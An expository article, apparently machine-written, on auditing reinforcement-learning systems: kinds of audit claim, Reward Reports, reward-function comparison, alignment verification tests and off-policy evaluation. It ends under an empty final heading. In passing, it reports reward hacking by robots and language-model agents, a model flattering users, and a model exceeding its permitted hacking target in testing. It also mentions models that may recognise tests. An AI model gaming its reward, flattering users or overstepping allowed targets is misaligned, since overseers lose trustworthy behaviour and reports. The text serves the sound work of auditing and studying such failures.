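# Auditing reinforcement-learning systems before and after deployment: what audits can and cannot establish about aligned behaviour

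## Reinforcement-learning systems and what an audit of one can claim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to act by trial and error. Its designers supply a numerical score, the *reward*, and a procedure that searches for behaviour with a high score. The approach suits tasks where people can judge a result more easily than they can specify the steps to reach it. Engineers have used it to cool data centres, personalise health advice on phones and train chatbots. Because they do not specify the behaviour itself, they have to find out what the system has learned to do.

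An *audit* is an organised attempt to discover this. The system's maker or an outsider examines the system against stated criteria, then makes a claim and gives the evidence for it. The criteria usually concern *aligned behaviour*, meaning behaviour that matches what the people responsible for the setting intend, whatever score it receives. How strong the claim can be depends on some mechanics that a household thermostat illustrates.

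### The decision process

At any moment the room has a *state*, here its temperature. The thermostat takes an *action*, turning the furnace on or off. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "on below 19 degrees, off above 21". The room then warms or cools, the thermostat takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, since an engineer chose its thresholds. A reinforcement-learning thermostat would start with arbitrary thresholds, receive a reward at every step (say, minus the number of degrees between the actual and the desired temperature), and shift the thresholds towards values that produced more reward.

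The usual mathematical form of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that state $s'$ follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the current state and action carry all the information there is about the next state, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

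$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of successive decisions over which results count, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the ways events could unfold when $\pi$ chooses the actions.

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In a task with no fixed end, $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as an effective horizon, because discounting amounts to assuming that the process has probability $\gamma$ of continuing after each step (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). At $\gamma = 0.95$ the horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds for a controller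 that acts ten times a second.

The same terms fit a video app, a case study in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022). A video starts when the user opens the app, and the user can swipe to skip it. The action is the choice of the next video, based on what the user has watched and skipped. An engineer could write a policy by hand, such as showing recent videos on the topic this user most often watches to the end. But users might tire of the topic, and the policy would never reveal what else they like. With reinforcement learning, the designers specify only the general form of the policy and a reward, for which total watch-time is the natural candidate. The algorithm then tries out recommendations and adjusts the policy. Because the app does not observe the user's mood or plans for the evening, it has only a partial view of the state, and researchers call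 this version of the model a *partially observable* decision process.

The discount factor can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a lurid video holds a user for ten minutes, after which the user deletes the app, while a milder one holds the user for six minutes today and six tomorrow. Count each day as one step. With $\gamma = 0$, the lurid video earns more reward, 10 to 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the milder one earns more, 11.4 to 10, and the order flips at $\gamma = 2/3$. Gilbert and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, which may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign if the horizon is too short, or to crawl along below the speed limit to save fuel for congestion miles ahead if it is too long. Either policy could be optimal for the specification its designers wrote and still not suit the *application domain*, the real road with its other drivers and its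 rules. This gap leaves room for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way nobody intended.

### Why a policy is harder to check than a classifier

To test a classifier that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, an examiner sets aside images with known answers and counts how many it gets right. The classifier's answers don't affect which image comes next. If new patients resemble the old ones, its accuracy should be similar for them. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, treat classification as a special case of reinforcement learning, with accuracy as the reward and a horizon of one. A slightly richer case is the *contextual bandit*, in which the system acts and collects a reward but its action doesn't affect the next situation. A system that picks an advertisement for each visitor to a web page is roughly a contextual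 bandit.

With a longer horizon, actions start to shape what the system meets next. The probability of a whole run $\tau$ of states and actions is

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $p_0$ gives the chance of each starting state. The policy enters this product at every step, so a change of policy changes the situations in which the policy then has to act. A recommender that has shown someone twenty conspiracy videos makes its twenty-first choice for a viewer who may have no counterpart in the records of a more cautious predecessor. A test set from the predecessor's time can miss that viewer entirely, and a review of single recommendations can pass every one of the twenty.

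A labelled X-ray has a right answer that an auditor can check against, but a recommendation has only a reward, which may itself be wrong. A system's behaviour over time also depends on both its policy and the transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which describe the world and are usually unknown. An auditor with the policy's complete code therefore has only one of these two factors. Even that code is hard to interpret, because a saved copy of a trained network is an opaque function from observations to actions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) notes that a training log shows that a procedure ran but does not describe the behaviour it produced.

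### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interaction between a policy and its environment, and the thermostat example illustrates all three.

In *control feedback*, the basic loop, the system reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace because the room has cooled. In *behavioural feedback*, the system uses experience to revise that rule, called its policy. A smart thermostat does this when it learns from its own records to heat more aggressively in winter. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a plain-language account of the same scheme, notes that the current policy depends on data that past versions collected and shapes the data from which future versions will learn. *Exogenous feedback* is a change in the application domain that the deployed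 system causes but its training model leaves out. For example, the occupants dress differently because the house is warmer, or thousands of such thermostats across a region alter the load on the electricity grid.

In a news recommender, control feedback is the system's response to a reader's last click. Behavioural feedback can be more troubling. For example, the system can learn to offer more violent extremist material to someone who watches it, and responsibility for the result becomes hard to assign. Exogenous feedback affects people who don't use the recommender as readers. Editors, for example, notice which headlines it promotes and start to write clickbait, which changes the supply of articles that the designers had modelled as fixed.

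The designers' model determines which kind of feedback an effect is. A viewer's slowly changing taste is exogenous to a recommender that treats each choice as a separate bandit problem. If the recommender has a long horizon and rich enough observations, that change is part of the state, and the policy can learn to steer it. Extending the model to cover an effect can therefore let the system influence it, as well as removing a blind spot. An auditor can observe control feedback by running the policy in varied situations, but must also run the learning procedure to observe behavioural feedback. A simulator that contains only the designers' own model cannot show exogenous feedback. Researchers now study part of this feedback as performative effects, which are changes in an environment's dynamics or rewards that result from deploying a particular policy.

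Gilbert and colleagues concluded from this scheme in 2022 that mechanisms to audit reinforcement-learning systems "pre- and post-deployment are missing", and that designers therefore could not map how a given reward function would interact with a given domain. Designers had many tools for building rewards, such as adding terms, rescaling them or imitating recorded behaviour, but understood much less about what each tool did once people were involved. Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report, a regularly updated document on the system's design choices.

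The diagnosis came from a policy paper that argued from cases, several of them hypothetical, and acknowledged that the large social media sites still relied mostly on conventional machine learning. But research in robotics independently supports it. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, found that machine-learning methods gave weak guarantees, or none, about how a trained robot would behave in use. Bharadhwaj proposed that human auditors mark stretches of a robot's activity as acceptable or unacceptable, and that each robot ship with a sheet showing the results for each task, but stated explicitly that this was not a concrete framework. The part of the diagnosis about systems after release remains relevant. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), evaluation still concentrates on the period before deployment, even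 though data shift, users adapt to a system's outputs and people find new uses for it.

### What "before deployment" means

That phrase assumes that the system is finished at some point, which is true of some systems. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then released it as a fixed controller. With such a *frozen* policy, the auditor tests the same policy that will act after release, and only the world around it can change. A racing game hardly changes, but in a hospital or a city a frozen policy can fall out of date, and it cannot adjust.

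A *periodically retrained* system goes through a new pre-deployment stage with each version, because every retraining produces a new policy, partly from data that the old one generated. Evidence about one version carries over to the next only if someone shows that the differences between them do not matter. A full audit of every version is hardly practical for a large recommender, which, according to the 2022 white paper, its owners could retrain at most once a day.

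A system that *learns in use* never has a final policy. Before release, it has a starting policy and a rule for updating it, and an auditor can run that rule on simulated users to see what range of policies it produces. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two roles of a policy, as the object that learning optimises and as the mechanism that produces actions. Freezing a system stops the optimisation while the policy continues to produce actions, but a system that learns in use keeps optimising its policy as it acts.

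Gazi and colleagues note that researchers running clinical trials often have to fix the learning algorithm and its settings in advance, because changing them midway would invalidate the results. This gives an auditor something definite to examine, but judging the algorithm is still difficult. The standard measure is *regret*, the reward the learner forgoes compared with the best possible policy, and nobody can observe it in practice because nobody knows that policy. An algorithm with a good guarantee on total regret can also do badly for the first patients.

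Real projects mix these arrangements. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages walking, has been deployed four times, once with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, twice with adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and once with adults with obesity in the Southwest. In such programmes, an algorithm may learn during each deployment and researchers may redesign it before the next, when the population can also change.

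### Where language models fit

A language model generates text in small units called tokens. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of writing, and many then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, names reinforcement learning, pre-training and alignment as lines of work behind the model. OpenAI's safety overview lists grading during reinforcement learning among the places where the company made alignment improvements, so what the graders reward shapes how the model treats its users.

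The vocabulary of decision processes applies to language models with little change. Gilbert and colleagues treat the conversation so far as the state, the part of it that fits into the model's working memory as the observation, the tokens of a reply as the actions, and the user's answer as the environment's response. Training methods differ in how much of this structure they use. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning on human preferences as a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one, in which the model gives an answer, receives a score, and the episode ends. Training a model as an *agent*, which carries out a task over many steps, is a full decision process. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a text game. The model issues the command "go south", reads that it is in front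 of a garden, and must choose its next command based on that partial description of the game world.

A model's training may not match its use, which matters to auditors. For example, developers may train a model on single answers, while users hold long conversations with it. Its influence on web search or on how people write may also keep growing even though its parameters stay frozen.

### Five kinds of audit claim

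"The system passed its audit" could mean several different things. *Auditability Is Not One Property* splits the auditability of a trained policy into six properties, each with its own measure, and warns that passing one does not justify assuming another. Conclusions about behaviour need the same care, and they come in five kinds.

An *existence claim* states that a failure can happen. One reproducible run is enough to prove it, such as one in which the app recommends a violent video to a test account with a child's viewing history. Such a claim is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it does not show how often the failure happens. An unsuccessful search does not prove that the failure cannot happen, since the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

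A *rate claim* states how often a failure occurs under stated conditions, which include the version of the system, the tasks, the safeguards and the definition of failure. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Such rates depend heavily on the conditions. On OpenAI's safety benchmark for computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% when an automatic reviewer checked the model's actions. OpenAI had selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so neither rate is an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

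A *bound claim* states that a rate is no higher than some value. A test with no failures can support a bound on the failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of roughly $3/n$. A hundred trials without a failure therefore support a bound of about 3%, and ten thousand support a bound of about 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. These bounds apply to deployment only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Control theory can instead provide mathematical proofs. Bharadhwaj describes such guarantees for robots, but they depend on assumptions about how the environment behaves.

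An *objective claim* states what the system is pursuing. It would let auditors predict behaviour in untested situations, but it is hard to establish because different objectives can produce the same behaviour in every tested one. For example, a recommender that pursues watch-time and one that pursues the user's return tomorrow might choose identical videos for all the test accounts and differ only for a user who is about to quit. This is a problem of *identifiability*, because more evidence of the same kind would not separate the two hypotheses. Reading the reward function does not reveal the system's objective either, because the function specifies what the system was trained to maximise, and the policy may have learned something that merely coincided with it.

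An *effect claim* is a claim about how deployment will change the application domain, such as that headlines will become more sensational within a year. The change is measured against the same domain without the system, so it depends on more than the policy. For example, the same recommender might have no effect on editors when it serves one reader in a hundred, but change how they work once it serves nearly all readers. Before release, evidence for an effect claim has to come from a model of how people will respond or from earlier deployments elsewhere.

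## Writing down the intended behaviour and checking the reward against it

All five kinds of claim compare behaviour with a standard, so an audit has to start by choosing one. The auditor needs a statement of what people in the application domain want, separate from the reward function, and can then check where the reward departs from it. The reward function already exists and gives a number for any run, but a system trained to maximise that number will usually score well even if the reward is wrong, so an audit that used the reward as its standard would have the same error.

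### Four design choices

In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues name four choices that designers make before training, and attach a typical risk to each.

*Scoping the horizon* means deciding how far ahead consequences count. If the horizon is too short, Gilbert and colleagues' self-driving car brakes late at stop signs. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s². With a two-second horizon, the penalty for running the sign counts only once the car is within 30 metres, and it must then brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. This wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car drives slowly, which can provoke road rage. No single horizon suits all of driving, which includes reacting to obstacles, manoeuvres such as merging, and route planning. A longer horizon also needs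 information about more people and may carry it between roles that laws and customs keep apart, a risk Gilbert and colleagues call "inappropriate flow".

*Defining rewards* turns the aim into a measurable score, which risks reward hacking. Designers often have to use a stand-in for the real aim. For example, nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but a car can lose reward for hitting things.

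*Pruning information* means deciding what the system observes and which actions it can take. A self-driving car could watch pedestrians' eyes to predict who will step into the road, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone, which is far easier to learn. The risk is "regulatory capture". Once such cars dominate the roads, the things their sensors register become the things that matter in traffic, and public agencies may redesign streets to suit the cars.

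*Training multiple agents* means that several systems learn in each other's presence. Gilbert and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, the idea that using a metric for control can backfire once others respond to the metric strategically. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss. They want designers of such systems to show that losses cannot spread beyond a set limit.

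The choices and risks are only loosely paired, since a recommender that inflates watch-time fits both reward hacking and Goodhart's law. But each choice produces something specific that an auditor can ask for: a discount factor, a formula, a list of inputs, or a list of the other learners.

### Reward Reports

In a Reward Report, designers record these choices and their reasons. The template in Gilbert and colleagues' 2023 paper has six sections. Under *system details*, designers state who runs the system and for what period the reward applies. Under *optimisation intent*, they explain the goal, why a learned policy should beat a hand-written one, and what reward hacking others have seen in the domain. The *institutional interface* section covers the people affected and how they can contest a decision. *Implementation* covers the reward's formula and how engineers measure each part of it.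 These details matter in medicine because a reward built from patients' outcomes can bring confounding into training. Under *evaluation*, designers describe their tests and how far the results apply to real use. Under *system maintenance*, they set a date for the next review, list events that would trigger an earlier one, and include a changelog.

The most useful entry for an auditor may be the one that separates performance metrics, which the reward includes, from oversight metrics, which it leaves out. Training directly optimizes only the performance metrics. If the reward rises while an oversight metric worsens, the reward may be missing something people care about.

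A model card, an older form of documentation, describes a trained model's recommended uses, main test results and known ethical problems. Engineers can reuse the card for a face detector across products. A Reward Report describes the optimisation problem, starts before training and belongs to a single deployment. The main difference is that a Reward Report includes a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical system that steers automated cars to smooth traffic at a Californian motorway exit. After release, the average reward is lower than the simulation predicted, which triggers a review. The designers find that their 500-metre stretch of simulated road was too short for stop-and-go waves to form, and they extend it to 800 metres. The changelog records the failed prediction and the assumption behind it.

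Their fullest example of a real system is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report after corresponding with its designers. They recorded three possible goals (keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, or some sustainable mix of the two) and noted that Meta could still choose among them after release. Users could vote each message up or down, and a similar signal was later part of the reward change behind GPT-4o's flattery. But users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages and marked 1.15% as off-topic. If people vote only on exceptional replies, the chatbot could be much worse than these rates suggest. Paid testers had held conversations of 15 messages, which might not resemble real use. The report was most informative about what outsiders could not find out. Meta had not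 published a retraining schedule or said what would trigger a review, and the report's entry on measurement is blank.

There is little sign that developers have adopted the practice. The project's website offers a template and a guide for contributors, but names no company or regulator that uses the reports. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, a teaching text from the AI company Hugging Face, writes that the most influential systems are hidden inside largely unregulated corporations, so documenting them is left to the public. This seriously limits what can be documented, because outsiders rarely know the discount factor or the rewards that designers tried and rejected. Engineers do keep related records for their own use. For example, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, links every reported number to a record of the run that produced it.

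### How a system hacks its reward

Gilbert and colleagues explain reward hacking with a robot in a maze. The designers want it to find its way through. They have no direct measure of that, so they reward closeness to the goal:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=-\lVert x_t-x_d\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's position and $x_d$ is the goal. At every step the robot loses reward equal to the square of its distance from the goal, so it does best by getting there quickly. If there is open ground outside the walls, the quickest route may lead around the maze. The robot then learns to walk around it, because training compares routes only by their total reward and the formula has no term for going through the maze. The algorithm has worked correctly. Whether the result is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since it would be a success if they only needed a parcel delivered to the goal.

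Blocking the outside route does not make the reward right. Suppose the robot is in a dead end, one unit from the goal but behind a wall. The way out takes it to distances of 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. If it stays, it loses 1 at every step forever, a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. If it leaves, it loses 1, 4, 9, 16, 9, 4 and 1 and then nothing, a discounted total of about 32, so the optimal policy is to stay in the dead end. With $\gamma=0.99$, the robot would lose 100 by staying and about 43 by leaving, so it leaves. An auditor therefore can't judge this formula without knowing the discount factor.

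In language models, too, a higher reward does not always mean better work. Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *GRACE-DS* (2026), a test environment for data-science agents, scores their intermediate work with a "process reward" and checks the final result on a hidden test. When researchers told agents to maximise the process reward, it rose marginally at best, and quality on the hidden test fell. This effect came from prompting alone, so it does not show how far the two measures would diverge if agents were trained on that reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a public environment for studying the training case under controlled conditions. Researchers can use it to produce reward hacking deliberately and test methods of detecting it in systems whose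 reward comes from a written list of grading criteria.

### Removing terms and reading runs

To find out which part of a reward causes a behaviour, designers can perform an *ablation*: they remove one term, train again and compare the two policies. The reward of the hypothetical traffic system has three terms:

$$r(t)=v_{\text{des}}-\lvert v_{\text{des}}-v(t)\rvert-\alpha\sum_i\max\left(h_{\max}-h_i(t),\,0\right).$$

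The desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$ is 25 metres per second, $v(t)$ is the actual speed of the traffic, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the car ahead. With $h_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the last term penalises gaps shorter than a second.

Removing the first term, a constant, could change the best policy because a collision ends the simulated run. In traffic moving at 10 metres per second with safe gaps, the system receives $25-15=10$ per step, so a crash would forfeit all later rewards. Without the constant, it receives $-15$ per step, and the best policy might be to cause a crash to stop the negative rewards.

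Auditors can find problems in the weights even before any training. If ten cars each follow at half a second, the penalty is $0.1\times10\times0.5=0.5$. In slow traffic, the system would accept that much tailgating for an extra half a metre per second of speed, and a road-safety engineer can judge whether that trade is reasonable. Hand-written rewards often need such scrutiny. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, cites work from 2022 that found major flaws in published rewards for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks.

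Verma reports ablations on an agent that answers questions by searching. Training collapsed when the reward measured only answer accuracy, but not when it included several terms. Without the terms for behaviour, the agent made excessive tool calls. Such comparisons need enough data. In another of Verma's tests, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500. Removing terms one at a time can also miss duplicates, because dropping either of two terms that reward the same thing changes nothing.

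A variant that needs less computation rescores recorded behaviour instead of changing it. *GRACE-DS* did this with 3,360 recorded runs to see whether its conclusions depended on the weights in the process reward. Rescoring can show whether they do, but not how a system trained with the new weights would behave. An ablation also can't establish which reward is right. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes dishes. Its designers may see the task as building a dishwasher or as teaching a child to wash up, and several workable rewards may fit each view.

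The other basic check is to read complete runs. The total reward is only one number, but a full log records every observation, action and reward term, so a reviewer can see the robot walk around the maze. Good runs to start with are the highest-scoring ones, because a successful hack will be among them, and those where the reward and an oversight metric disagree. When reward rises and test results fall, Verma's first step is to inspect the separate reward components and audit the behaviour. Even a careful reader of logs will miss a wrong preference that has not yet affected any action.

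### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Rewards that produce the same behaviour can look very different. Suppose an agent with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ moves between two rooms, A and B. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in B and 0 for everything else, so the optimal policy is to go to B and stay there.

Now choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and change the reward to

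$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With $\Phi(A)=5$ and $\Phi(B)=0$, the rewards change as follows. The long-run value of an action is the discounted total reward the agent collects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

| Room and action | Original reward | New reward | Original long-run value | New long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −0.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
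| A, go to B | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B, go to A | 0 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Someone who read only the new rewards might conclude that the designers wanted the agent in A. Going to B costs 5, and leaving it pays 4.5. But the better action in each room is the same as before. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

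Every route from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this *potential-based shaping* never changes the optimal policies. They also showed that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition probabilities, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) recount in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

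The original use of the result was constructive, since it told designers which hints they could safely add to speed up learning. For an auditor who wants to infer a reward from behaviour, it is an obstacle. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity several kinds of data leave even when the supply is infinite. They treat the data as a function $f$ of the true reward, and the thing one wants to compute from the reward as another function $g$. The data suffice if

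$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. So ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. The two rewards in the table are interchangeable for someone who only wants an optimal policy.

Other ambiguities matter when conditions change. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available, so no number of tests under that condition would reveal the difference. If A becomes unreachable after release, the agent will pursue C, the outcome the user likes least.

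### Measuring the distance between rewards

When auditors have two reward functions in hand, they can compare them without training a policy on either. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance for this, called EPIC, that ignores differences of the harmless kind. It first puts each reward into a standard form. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a step that starts in state $s$, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The standardised reward is

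$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. The second step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every reward does not change the distance either.

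Comparing rewards directly can reveal differences that don't show up in behaviour. In a small grid world, two rewards, Path and Cliff, produce the same optimal route when every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid a fall, so the two optimal routes differ.

In a larger experiment, an agent had to get around a wall to a goal. Rewards learned from direct labels or from comparisons between runs were close to the true reward by EPIC, and policies trained on them did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the wall. The researchers then built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained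 on the true reward. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on those of an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, because a comparison can only detect differences in the situations that the sample covers.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the reward lost by optimising the wrong function. However, *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC does not bound this loss as a share of the available reward, which is what one usually wants to know, and that a large distance does not guarantee a large worst-case loss. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), calculating the distance exactly requires every possible transition, so it is feasible only in small environments.

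The larger difficulty is that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, so EPIC is better suited to comparing the rewards of two versions of a system, or several rewards learned by different methods. Gleave and colleagues suggest that if most of the learned rewards agree, they are more likely to be right. However, rewards learned by methods that share a flaw could also agree.

### When a short test is enough

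An auditor may not need to know a system's exact reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driving test, a short list of questions that would certify any agent. They count a policy $\pi'$ as aligned to within $\epsilon$ if

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $V_R^*$ is the best achievable long-run value under the human's reward $R$ and $V_R^{\pi'}$ is the value the agent achieves. Exact alignment means $\epsilon=0$.

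Their method assumes that human and agent both value situations by adding up weighted features, so that $R(s)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(s)$ for the human and $R'(s)=\mathbf{w}'^{\top}\phi(s)$ for the agent. In each state, the tester takes an optimal action $a$ and a worse action $b$, both judged by the human's reward. The agent's weights must also favour $a$:

$$\mathbf{w}'^{\top}\left(\Phi^{(s,a)}-\Phi^{(s,b)}\right)>0,$$

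where $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking $a$ and then following the human's optimal policy. Many of these inequalities turn out to be redundant. The tester discards those and uses the remainder for every agent. The strict inequality excludes an agent whose weights are all zero. Such an agent is indifferent to everything, so it might behave perfectly in a test and do anything at all later.

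In one example, an agent crossing an island earns 50 points for reaching a goal, but loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. The tester asks whether the agent would rather reach the goal or cover more land, and whether it would rather cross land or water. Any agent that meets the assumptions and answers both questions correctly is exactly aligned on that island. Under stronger conditions, where the tester can design the test environments and inspect the agent's entire optimal policy in each, two environments are enough to verify alignment to within $\epsilon$ across infinitely many others with the same states and human reward.

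These results assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward, uses the same features as the human, and truthfully answers questions about its weights, values or preferences. If the tester can only watch the agent act, no finite number of queries allows exact verification. For example, an agent that picks a good action 99% of the time in some state has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of passing 100 checks there. Brown and colleagues offer only rules of thumb for this case, such as testing the states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

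Another weakness is that testers can seldom write down their own values as a formula. Brown and colleagues tried to infer those values from choices between simulated drives. When a known reward function stood in for the human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%. The 2024 dissertation on robot navigation still credits this work with formally introducing the problem, and leaves new verification methods to others.

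The assumptions fit a planning program with an explicit reward better than they fit a trained network. When a language model answers a question about its preferences, the answer is an action shaped by training, and it may not predict what the model will do in a long task. If the model can recognise a test, even correct actions during it may be consistent with several different objectives.

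## Estimating a new policy's results from old records

After choosing a measure of good results, an auditor needs to know how a new policy scores on it. Running the policy would show this directly, but it could injure patients or crash cars. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates how the policy would have performed from existing records, which often cover decisions by doctors, drivers or an earlier version of the system. The *logging policy*, $\mu$, produced the records, and the *target policy*, $\pi$, is the one being evaluated. If the records include an oversight metric, the auditor can estimate the target policy's performance on that instead of on the training reward.

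### Reweighting old runs

Suppose a web shop showed each visitor a red or a blue button at random, and the target policy always shows red. The average result among visitors who saw red then estimates the target policy's result. *Importance sampling* extends this idea to unequal probabilities and long runs. It gives each recorded run a weight, which is the run's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

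$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The probabilities of starting states and transitions appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The auditor therefore needs no model of the application domain, only the action probabilities of the two policies. With $n$ runs, where run $i$ has weight $w_i$ and discounted total reward $G_i$, the estimate is

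$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i.$$

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible sets of records is the target policy's true value:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w(\tau)G(\tau)]=\sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)G(\tau)=J(\pi).$$

The derivation requires *overlap*, which means that the logging policy must sometimes take every action the target policy would take in the same situation. Suppose that 5% of the target policy's runs would include an action the logging policy never took, and that results range from 0 to 1. The records contain nothing about those runs, so the true value could lie anywhere in a range 0.05 wide, however many records there are. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this problem across the sciences, concludes that without overlap the data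 can yield only bounds.

The cancellation also requires that there is no hidden *confounding*, in which something missing from the records influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, half of a hospital's patients might be severely ill, with no record of which ones. A treatment raises survival from 40% to 50% among the severely ill and from 80% to 90% among the others. Doctors treat 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others, so without data on severity, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of treatment. Importance sampling then estimates that 58% would survive if doctors treated everyone and 72% if they treated no one. The true figures are 70% and 60%, so the estimates rank the two policies in the wrong order. More records would reduce the random error in the estimates but not this bias.

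Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistic can verify that the records include every confounder. People who know the domain have to judge whether they do. The problem is much smaller when the logging policy is a program. If a recommender chooses at random with probabilities that depend only on recorded inputs, and stores those probabilities, no unrecorded factor can have influenced its choices.

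Even then, the estimate applies only if the domain still responds to actions as it did when the records were made, and deployment can change how it responds.

### How quickly the evidence runs out

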